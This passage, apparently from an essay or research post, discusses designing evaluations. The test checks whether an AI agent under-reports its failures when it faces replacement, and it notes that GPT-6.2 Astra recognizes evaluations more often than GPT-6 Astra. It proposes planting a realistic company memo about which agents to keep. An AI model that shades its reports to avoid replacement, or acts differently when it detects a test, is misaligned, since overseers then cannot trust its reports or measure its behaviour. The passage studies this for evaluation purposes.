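An unchanged score would be weaker evidence, because the model might not believe that anyone will replace it, or it might recognize the experiment and report every failure. According to the OpenAI overview that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Researchers could make the consequences more believable by putting them in an ordinary document that the agent reads during the job, such as a company memo about which agents to keep. After the agent writes its summary, they could ask it what the memo means for it.
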